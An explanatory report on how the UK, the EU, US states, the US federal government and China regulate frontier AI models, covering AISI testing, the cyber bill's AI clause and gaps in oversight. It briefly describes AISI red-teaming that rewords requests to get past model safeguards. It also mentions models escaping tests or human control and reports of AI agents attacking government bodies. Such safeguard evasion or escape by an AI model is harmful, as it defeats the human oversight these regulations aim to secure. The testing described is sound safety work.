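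### Why the developer mostly escapes

In each of these cases, the law regulates a service offered to the public, so for a bank's assistant it applies to the bank. The FCA can order the bank to stop using the model, but it has no general power to order the developer to retrain the model, hand over test results or delay the next version.

The bank can ask for those things in its contract, but a large developer has little reason to agree. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems. Those firms often have fewer resources, and they are less able to spot a risk or prevent the harm. The committee also found that no single body co-ordinates the many regulators concerned. Four of them meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but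 it has no powers of its own. If one fault in a model leads to bad pension advice, a missed diagnosis and a leak of personal data, three regulators may each see only one of those harms.

Some of the most serious risks don't belong to any sector. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, or break out of a test and into other people's computers, there may be no bank, clinic or similar organisation for a sector regulator to question.

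A few British laws can apply directly to developers. Data protection law can apply to a foreign developer that trains on the personal data of people in the UK. The Treasury can also designate a company as a "critical third party" to the financial sector, which lets financial regulators make rules for it. In January 2026, a Commons committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies.

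Discussing copyright at the Labour conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it is currently illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, and that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports the view of John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, that this overstates English law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other material, they risk a civil suit from its owners, but this is not a ban on developing models.

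The claim is even weaker against a developer abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its photographs to train an image generator, but by the time of the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence the training took place in the UK, and it dropped that part of the case. Copyright law may discourage companies from training a frontier model in Britain, but it doesn't stop them from training one in Texas and selling access to it in Britain.

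### What AISI does

AISI covers the part of the problem that sector regulators can't. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Ministers then defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI "whether accidental or deliberate" (quoted in Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing). In February 2025 they changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and narrowed its work to serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

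To have a model tested before release, the developer gives AISI's staff access to a near-final version, usually through an API. The testers give it tasks related to a particular danger, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice network, or answering questions that would help someone grow a virus. They also attack the safeguards by trying to word requests so that the model gives help it should refuse. They report the results to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

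These tests can improve a product. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way round the safeguards of every model it had tested, but that doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Developers have some reason to co-operate, because they get free testing by skilled attackers and, through AISI, can draw on government knowledge about weapons that they could not lawfully gather themselves.

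Developers can also refuse testing. At the Bletchley summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but within months the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

AISI's access to frontier models was still uncertain in the autumn of 2026. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from a gathering of developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, at least for the time being, and AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The talks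 were needed because AISI has no legal right of access. The US government can also override whatever a laboratory has agreed with the UK government, as it showed in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models.

After testing a model, AISI cannot order the developer to fix a fault, postpone the release or report an incident. Narayan told the companies that same day, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This is only advice in the UK, whereas under the AI Act the Commission could issue a similar instruction as an order backed by a fine.

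Brussels has the opposite weakness, with legal powers over models but only a few dozen officials, too few to examine them thoroughly. AISI's technical skill also gives it influence at home. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. It said that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and said he would publish it.

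The government can do little about the models, so it has worked to protect their likely targets. Narayan's statement describes two pilot programmes in which officials used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 government departments' software. The government is extending that work and planning for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Stronger defences help no matter who built the attacking model, even if it has open weights and no developer can withdraw it.

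### The frontier law that never arrived

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's programme, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would come within a year. The bill was meant to turn the companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers.

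Early in 2025 the government delayed the bill, partly because it was reluctant to act without the new Trump administration. By the summer it was discussing a larger bill that would also cover copyright, the subject of a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. This tied a narrow proposal about a handful of laboratories to a much harder question, on which any answer would offend someone powerful. The government put the larger bill off to a later session of Parliament.

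The Guardian reported in September 2026 that the government of Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, had also planned to make testing before release compulsory, but had let the plan lapse. The Labour politician Jonathan Reynolds has argued against such a law, saying it could lead to Britain losing access to new models.

Burnham's government then abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written the white paper and would have been responsible for a frontier bill. Narayan now works from the Cabinet Office, and the business and culture departments have added science and digital policy to their titles. A taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the prime minister on AI. The reorganisation puts AI closer to the centre of government but broke up the team that had spent two years on the bill.

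It was unclear that autumn what ministers wanted in its place. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the Commons business committee in a letter that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the party conference, he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". By 12 October he had promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and a week later the government tabled its clause.

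### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The government had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 for other reasons. The bill extends 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as power, water, transport and hospitals, to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. It adds data centres and companies that run other firms' IT, and lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" that essential services depend on.

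AI barely featured in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a debate in July 2026, parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse (2026), in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*), and several tried to add AI to it. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service, according to UK Parliament's amendment list for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They wanted to make ministers say whether the bill covered language models and agents.

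The Labour MP Alex Sobel went further with an amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, which covered emergencies in which an AI system used by a data centre had helped to compromise an important network. The Commons did not consider it. Peers took up the idea of such a "kill switch" in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). A British minister could turn off a data centre in Slough, but that would achieve little if the dangerous model were running in Virginia.

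The government's own clause followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its stated purpose is to let the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. A week earlier, ministers had said they also wanted reports of near misses and better protection for essential services against AI systems that escape human control.

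*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith says it would give ministers wide discretion over when to inspect a developer, examine its systems or make it run its own tests, and they could penalise a developer that refused. The bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier, for instance because an energy company or a data centre uses its model.

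Smith is right that a company's nationality is no protection, and it could hardly be otherwise when nearly all frontier developers are foreign. "Anywhere in the world" still gives too wide an impression of who is covered. In the bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a critical supplier only if four conditions are met:

- the company supplies goods or services directly to an essential service or to another firm that the bill regulates;
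- it relies on network and information systems to do so;
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service;
- the disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in the UK.

OpenAI would plausibly meet this test if a power company used GPT-6 to help run its control room, but a laboratory would not meet it just because its chatbot is popular with British students. Smith's other example, a company that builds on an open-weight model, is doubtful. The company downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, perhaps without the developer's knowledge, so it is hard to say that the developer supplies a service directly or relies on its own network to provide one.

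Her criticism of the discretion given to ministers is stronger. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so ministers will settle much of the detail in regulations, which Parliament can accept or reject but cannot normally amend. Ministers had said on 12 October that they would work through the measures with parliamentarians and technical experts. They published the clause seven days later, at the last stage of the bill where members could make substantial changes. That left members only a week before the debate of 26 October, which Smith expected to be the only real chance to examine the first British power over frontier developers.

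The bill as introduced sets two main levels of fine for breaches of its security and reporting rules. The higher is up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the lower is up to £10 million or 2%. If the higher level applies to the new AI duties, a developer with a turnover of £20 billion would risk a fine of up to £800 million, compared with £600 million under the AI Act's 3% limit. The fine could be hard to collect from a company with few assets in the UK.

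A separate power in the same bill may matter more to foreign developers. In August the government proposed letting ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular vendor, or to remove its products, on national security grounds. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that the proposal adapts the power the UK used to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, and that ministers could keep the vendor's name secret. Because the order goes to the British customer, the government needs no co-operation from the vendor or its home state. But the power is crude, because a hospital that has to remove an AI supplier's product loses its benefits along with its risks, and the model remains unchanged everywhere else.

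None of this yet amounts to a law on frontier AI. The Commons business committee reported on 18 November that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The clause depends on regulations that ministers must first write and consult on, so no developer had duties under it in early December 2026. Even in full operation, it would cover a model only if customers such as power stations used it, so it would not cover an unreleased model inside a laboratory.

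### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks after opening its inquiry on 13 October. It began by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This table lists the report's ten gaps on the left and the nearest thing the UK has to fill each one on the right.

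| Gap | What exists at present |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds | Each developer's own safety policy |
| No statutory power to get access to models | AISI's voluntary arrangements; the cyber clause, for some developers, once it is in force |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI's tests, when a developer agrees to them |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | General criminal and civil law |
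| No safety evidence required before release | Whatever developers choose to publish |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Duties to report breaches of personal data and cyber incidents at essential services |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Sector regulators' powers over the firms that use a model |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing specific to open weights |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Negligence, contract and consumer law, with much of the risk passed on to deployers |
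| Weak protection for whistleblowers | General employment law, which does little for a researcher in California |

Some gaps are easier to close than others. Parliament could require developers to report incidents involving British users without adding much work, since the companies must already report serious ones to the EU's AI Office. Defining acceptable risk is much harder. The EU has not done so either, and leaves each company to set its own risk tiers. The eighth gap may be impossible for any one country to close, because a British ban on publishing dangerous weights would not stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from releasing them online.

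The committee thinks no single instrument is enough. It recommends targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be the largest change. It would resemble the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable and leaves each employer to work out how. A general duty doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, but it leaves developers unsure what they must do until a regulator or a court decides, and there is little settled practice on frontier models to guide either.

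The committee proposes a regulator to enforce the duty. AISI has the expertise, but engineers at a laboratory may talk frankly to its testers about a worrying result because the testers can't fine anybody. They would talk less freely to an enforcement agency, and probably with a lawyer present. A separate regulator would avoid that problem if it hired its own specialists, but it would have to draw on the same small pool as AISI. If it relied on AISI's findings instead, laboratories would become wary of AISI anyway. The present arrangement has a worse flaw, however, because a laboratory with something to hide can decline the test.

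The government has two months, until mid-January 2027, to reply to the report. The closest it has come to answering so far was on 30 November, when Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, questioned Prime Minister Burnham in Parliament. Burnham offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency from developers (including rapid reports of incidents), checks by independent experts who might work inside the laboratories, and AI as a force for good, with the most capable models kept away from bad actors. Byrne welcomed the principles, saying they echoed his committee's report.

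They match several of the ten gaps, especially on incidents and verification, but Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation ahead of the UK's G20 presidency. Byrne asked whether the laboratories would go along with them, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

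## Why did the UK and the EU choose different approaches?

The UK was still in the EU when officials in Brussels began the work that led to the AI Act, and it applied the same product safety and data protection law as France or Germany. By late 2026, a frontier developer owed the European Commission duties that it did not owe any British authority. People usually explain the split by the EU's legal system, the timing of each proposal, Brexit, the size of the two markets, American influence or changes in the UK's political leadership. Some of these came too late to have caused the original split, though they may explain why it lasted.

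| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | House of Lords AI committee | Advises against a general AI law and prefers existing regulators |
| July 2019 | Ursula von der Leyen, about to become Commission president | Promises legislation on AI |
| January 2020 | UK | Leaves the EU |
| April 2021 | European Commission | Proposes the AI Act |
| July 2022 | British government | Proposes non-statutory principles for existing regulators to apply |
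| November 2022 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | British government | Confirms its approach in a white paper |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators | Agree on the AI Act, with a new chapter on general-purpose models |

### A market of 27 countries

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect people from a technology. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because the article's predecessor did not allow the EU to regulate the market in general. To use Article 114, the Commission therefore has to show that national laws obstruct trade or probably will.

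According to a European Parliament summary of the 2021 proposal, the Commission argued that some member states were already exploring national rules on AI, and that differing rules would split the market. The evidence for this was thin. In its 2020 white paper, the Commission had cited a German advisory body's recommendations, a prototype Danish data ethics label and a voluntary certification scheme in Malta, none of which would have stopped a company in one member state from selling software in another.

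Article 114 therefore explains how the EU could legislate more than why it wanted to. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU*, Marusvić argues that the EU once used the article merely to open up trade, but now uses it to build a regulated market that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) shows the political motive more clearly. National leaders had been asking for action on AI since 2017. In October 2020 the European Parliament passed a resolution with a draft law attached, and von der Leyen had promised to respond to such resolutions with legislation.

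EU officials based the form of the AI Act on product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on how to market products. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), that framework now covers more than 70 regulations and directives, on products ranging from toys to pressure vessels. Under it, a manufacturer checks its product against the EU's requirements, sometimes with an outside assessor, then puts a CE mark on it and can sell it in every member state. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that these checks also apply to imports, so foreign manufacturers were already used to them.

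The UK did not need a statute to prevent conflicting AI laws within its borders, because England and Scotland were unlikely to pass them. Its Parliament can also legislate on almost anything without having to show that there is an obstacle to trade. The UK already had regulators with long experience of banks, medicines and broadcasting.

This explanation accounts well for the EU's choice of a single law and the way officials drafted it, but less well for British inaction. The UK had run the same product safety system for decades and kept most of it after Brexit, so its civil servants could have drafted a similar act. Like the UK, South Korea has one national market and established regulators, yet its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024.

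### Before and after ChatGPT

Product safety law depends on what a product is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on such models. GPT-3 had existed for less than a year, and few people outside the industry had used it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that year that a vendor could avoid the draft's ban on systems intended to manipulate people by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it.

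Legislators filled the gap in stages. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. It adopted this position six days after ChatGPT's release, so most of the drafting came earlier. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and asked for duties on "foundation models". In November France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. The compromise of December 2023 produced the Act's two tiers of duties and its code of practice.

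The British government chose its more flexible approach before ChatGPT was released, so the difference can't be explained by the EU legislating too early while the UK waited to see the technology. The government's policy paper of July 2022 proposed six principles, no new statute and a leading role for existing regulators. The white paper that followed ChatGPT merged two of the principles and kept the rest of the plan.

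Timing did more to shape how each side handled frontier models. The EU was still considering a bill when ChatGPT arrived, so worried legislators could amend it. The UK had no such bill, so when ministers became concerned about the most capable models in 2023, their quickest option was to hire people to test those models, and they founded AISI.

### Brexit and the search for investment

The UK and the EU could hardly have diverged so far without Brexit, because the AI Act would have applied in the UK on the same dates as in other member states. Brexit also gave ministers a reason to publicise any difference. In August 2021 Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, announced plans to move away from parts of the EU's data protection law. A senior British official later called the EU's AI rules "draconian", according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Is the UK falling behind the EU on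 AI regulation?*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that his company might leave the EU, which seemed to confirm that there was business to win, though he soon withdrew the threat.

Labour was less interested than the Conservatives in distancing the UK from the EU, but just as keen to attract investment. When Keir Starmer launched his AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, he said he wanted Britain to "win the global race" and announced £14 billion of inward investment, according to A&L Goodbody's *UK Government AI Opportunities Action Plan unveiled*.

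Brexit allowed the UK to choose a different approach from the EU's, but didn't determine what it would choose. The Lords committee had already recommended sector regulators in 2018, while EU law still bound the UK. Ministers had talked most about diverging on data protection, yet the UK's 2025 Act left most of the EU-derived law in place, partly because British firms need data to keep flowing from Europe. Labour has since negotiated closer ties with the EU. *The UK-EU reset and the role of devolution* (Deb, 2026) lists emissions trading, food and plant health rules, and energy as the areas for possible agreements. AI is not on the list, so the government left AI out even though it wanted to align with the EU in some other fields.

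The wish for investment distinguishes the UK from the EU even less. In its memorandum, the Commission also wrote of encouraging businesses and keeping Europe's technological lead, and France announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, when the AI Act was already in force. Politicians on both sides wanted the same investment but disagreed about whether companies would prefer few rules or settled ones.

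### Size and nerve

The EU has a larger market than the UK, so it can demand more of developers before they withdraw. British ministers have openly worried about this. Smith goes further, arguing that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and needs quick access to foreign models for its cyber defences as well as its economy.

Yet the UK has been willing to confront large American companies. Seven months after the AI white paper, it passed the Online Safety Act, which allows heavy fines for platforms, most of them American. South Korea passed its AI law even though its market, with about 52 million people, is smaller than the UK's. The maximum fine under that law is 30 million won, or roughly £15,000, perhaps because higher fines would drive companies out of a smaller market.

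A social network that leaves Britain loses its British users and the advertising revenue they bring in. A frontier model developer loses much less if it holds back its newest model for a few months and keeps selling the previous one. Ministers may therefore reasonably fear a law on frontier models more than a law on social media. The EU's larger size doesn't remove this problem. Negele and colleagues conclude that even Europe's main strategic levers give it limited influence over AI.

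### The American connection

The UK works more closely with the United States on intelligence and defence than any EU member does, and its AI policy has at times followed Washington's. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. That September the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, and American companies promised to invest about £31 billion in Britain. Three months later the US government suspended the deal over unrelated trade disputes, including one about Britain's tax on digital services.

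The United States has put pressure on the EU as well as the UK. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on any country with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American companies, which covered both the EU's regulations and the British tax. Negele and colleagues describe Europe as dependent on the United States for security guarantees, energy supplies and digital infrastructure. Nearly all the leading models that Europeans use are also American, so dependence alone cannot explain why the EU has a statute and the UK does not.

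The timing also fits poorly with the idea that US pressure shaped the UK's approach. When the UK chose that approach, the Biden administration was moving towards more oversight of frontier models, and in October 2023 it ordered developers to report their safety tests. EIP's *Reining IT in* notes that the British principles resembled the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which also had five principles and no legal force. The resemblance is evidence of similar thinking, but it is little evidence of pressure.

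American influence is a much better explanation for why Labour held back its frontier AI bill in early 2025. Ministers could give way simply by not introducing the bill. The EU faced similar hostility, but its Act was already law, and repealing it would have required a proposal from the Commission and approval from both the Parliament and the Council.

### Five prime ministers

The Commission has had one president since it proposed the AI Act, while the UK has had five prime ministers. Responsibility for British AI policy moved to a new science and technology department in February 2023, and moved again when Andy Burnham abolished that department. Peter Kyle promised a frontier AI bill within a year when he was technology secretary, but moved to another post ten months later.

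Turnover like this helps explain why the bill never appeared, since a manifesto promise depends on whoever is in office. A law proposed by the Commission can survive the departure of the people who wrote it, because the Parliament and the Council each have their own negotiators working on it. But turnover can't explain the original choice, because Conservative and Labour governments both kept the sectoral approach.

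The best explanation probably combines two of these accounts. European institutions had strong reasons to pass a single law, and the draft happened to be still open to amendment when frontier models became a public concern. The British government had no comparable need for a law and no bill in progress. By the time it wanted one, ministers had to consider American objections and had little time in office to overcome them.

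### Flexibility or certainty

Supporters of the British approach argue that nobody knows what the next generation of models will do, so legislators are likely to write the wrong rules. Their best evidence is the EU's AI Act. The Commission spent about two years preparing its draft, but the release of ChatGPT nineteen months after publication exposed the largest omission, the lack of specific rules for general-purpose models. The EU later had to postpone the Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards that firms needed weren't ready. A sector regulator can revise its guidance in weeks. Its staff also know their field, and someone who has spent ten years on pension mis-selling will notice a dangerous answer about pensions that a general AI inspector might miss.

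The European reply is that a regulator can be flexible only within the powers it already has. The EU did overlook general-purpose models, but its legislators corrected the mistake before the Act became law, and the Commission can now compel OpenAI to answer questions. Under the UK's adaptable system, no regulator imposed a general safety duty on a frontier developer during the same period, because none had the authority. Baker McKenzie's *UK vs EU approach to regulating AI* also identified a risk that regulators without a central authority would take diverging approaches. To address this, the white paper proposed shared guidance, central monitoring and a joint "sandbox" in which firms could test products under the supervision of several regulators. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights still found the law "patchy and confused".

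The first argument for the AI Act is that a single statute can cover harms that belong to no sector, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, as well as those that do, such as bad financial advice. It can also place the duty on the company able to fix the fault. A start-up in Lyon is subject to the same rules as its customers in Warsaw and can plan several years ahead. If a developer and the Commission disagree about what the law means, a court can decide.

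A British sceptic would answer that the Act offers less certainty than it seems to. Companies set their own risk tiers, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties at short notice. Any mistake in the Act also applies in 27 countries. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried in 2021 that the Act would prevent member states from adopting legitimate AI policies, which would make it harder to find out whether a different rule worked better.

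Each philosophy suits some parts of the problem better than others. The British argument is persuasive for banks and hospitals, which already have knowledgeable regulators with real powers. The EU's high-risk rules could duplicate those regulators' work. But the British argument is weak for frontier developers, because they have no sector regulator.

### Northern Ireland

One part of the UK, Northern Ireland, still follows much EU law on goods. The Windsor Framework, part of the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, keeps that law in force there to avoid checks on the Irish border. When the EU amends or replaces a law on the Framework's list, the change normally applies in Northern Ireland automatically. An entirely new EU law applies there only if the Joint Committee, a body of UK and EU representatives, agrees.

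The AI Act fell into both categories. Six of its articles amend older laws on products such as tractors, motorcycles and ships' equipment, and these amendments applied automatically. An Assembly committee decided against an inquiry in July 2024, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. Nobody used the Stormont Brake, which lets 30 Assembly members ask the British government to block a changed EU rule.

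The rest of the Act took longer. In a November 2025 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament that it would apply in Northern Ireland only if the Joint Committee agreed. The committee agreed on 10 November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025) contains the EU's proposed text, which covered the Act only so far as it sets conditions for placing products on the market, or for putting them into service where that affects trade in products.

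That wording clearly covers an AI system that controls a lift or a medical scanner. It probably doesn't cover a frontier model that someone in Belfast uses over the internet, because that is a service. This is arguable, because *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the AI Act treats every AI system within its scope as a "product" for the purposes of market surveillance. Either way, the practical effect on frontier developers should be small, because they already have to meet the Act's duties to sell in Dublin.

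The effect will be more noticeable for manufacturers, such as a Belfast firm making industrial presses that use AI to stop when a worker's hand comes too close. The Digital Omnibus amends the EU's machinery rules so that the Commission can add AI requirements for some such equipment by August 2028, and Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy confirms that this amendment applies there automatically. In a letter to the Assembly, the Cabinet Office (2026) said the requirements would cover only machinery that uses AI as a safety component and already needs an outside assessment. It expected no significant effect on trade with Great Britain, because most suppliers sell mainly to the EU and will comply anyway. It added that manufacturers would probably struggle to get a CE mark without meeting the new rules, even if the rules did not apply in Northern Ireland.

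Irish Legal News' *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act* quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who warned of a deepening "regulatory gulf" between Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK. The government answers that Northern Irish firms keep access to both markets. It also told the Assembly that it would consider AI requirements when it updates the machinery rules for Great Britain. British product law could therefore end up close to the EU's without the UK adopting the AI Act.

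### Are they converging?

The EU and the UK both moved on AI regulation in 2026, but on different subjects. The EU postponed duties under its AI law for high-risk uses such as recruitment and lending, where the UK relies on existing regulators. The EU did not relax its rules for frontier models. The British government asked Parliament for new powers, and is moving towards the EU's approach to frontier models.

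The British government hasn't copied the European design, though. A company that sold a powerful chatbot only to the public would have a full set of duties in the EU but might have none under the British cyber clause, which covers suppliers to essential services.

The two sides' institutions are becoming more alike than their laws. The EU has found that it needs the kind of expertise the UK built first, so the AI Office is recruiting staff and calling on outside experts. British ministers now want legal powers, which the EU established first, though not necessarily for AISI.

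The UK and the EU seem to be moving in the same direction more because of shared experience than imitation. Breese connects the growing pressure on British ministers to reports that American companies' AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The same series of incidents prompted the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. More incidents would probably push both sides further in the same direction, whatever their original philosophies.

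Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" on AI. The regulations his ministers write under the cyber bill would be a better sign of convergence. Ministers could adopt the EU's definition of a serious incident and its reporting deadlines, which developers in the European market already have to follow or match. They have not yet committed to this.

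## What happens when one model falls under several countries' rules?

A developer that offers one frontier model worldwide has to follow the law where it is based and everywhere it sells the model. In late 2026 that can mean the EU's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, American export controls and Chinese rules on public AI services. Overlapping requirements and important gaps are more common among these laws than contradictions, which are rare.

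Two rules conflict when a developer can't obey one without breaking the other. They duplicate each other when the developer can obey both but has to do similar work for each. A gap is a risk that no rules cover, or that the rules don't cover in a place where it matters.

Apparent conflicts between countries' rules are often only duplication. If one authority requires an incident report within 72 hours and another allows 15 days, a developer can comply with both by reporting to each within 72 hours. The two requirements would conflict only if one country's law forbade the developer to tell the other country's authority.

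### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a short transparency report when they release such a model.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments with each new model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

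California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which for a single violation is far below the AI Act's maximum fine. The state can't refuse permission for a release or order a developer to withdraw a model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter bill, then cut it back to resemble California's SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that the final text dropped the first version's requirement for outside evaluations and its protections for whistleblowers. The main differences from SB 53 are a shorter deadline for incident reports, a new supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315, which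 does require outside evaluations.

### The federal government

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, the White House considered requiring a review before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

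The federal government nevertheless has strong powers under export control law. Its 12 June order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made Anthropic switch both models off for every customer worldwide. No European or Californian authority has forced a developer to do that with a frontier model. But export controls are a poor substitute for safety law, because they let the government stop foreigners from using a model without requiring the developer to test it, publish anything or report an accident.

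Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals, and none is law. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they would go beyond that:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
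- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm outsiders.

Each proposal would leave stronger state laws in place, so a large developer would have to follow federal rules as well as those of California and New York. President Trump's administration wants to limit state laws instead. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House asked Congress in a March 2026 paper to override burdensome ones. For now, developers have to treat the state laws as valid.

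### China

China has no single AI statute either. Its closest equivalent to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Measures mainly regulate content. For example, a provider that finds its model producing illegal material must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and tell the authorities.

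These rules don't depend on compute, so a small chatbot offered to the public can be subject to more requirements than a huge model used only in a laboratory. An official safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI but isn't binding.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. Chinese rules therefore matter mostly to Chinese developers, who must also meet the AI Act's requirements if they sell in the EU.

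### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Place | Who is covered | Duties before release | Deadline for incident reports | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates the model | In the upper tier: notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and secure the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Yes, within the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
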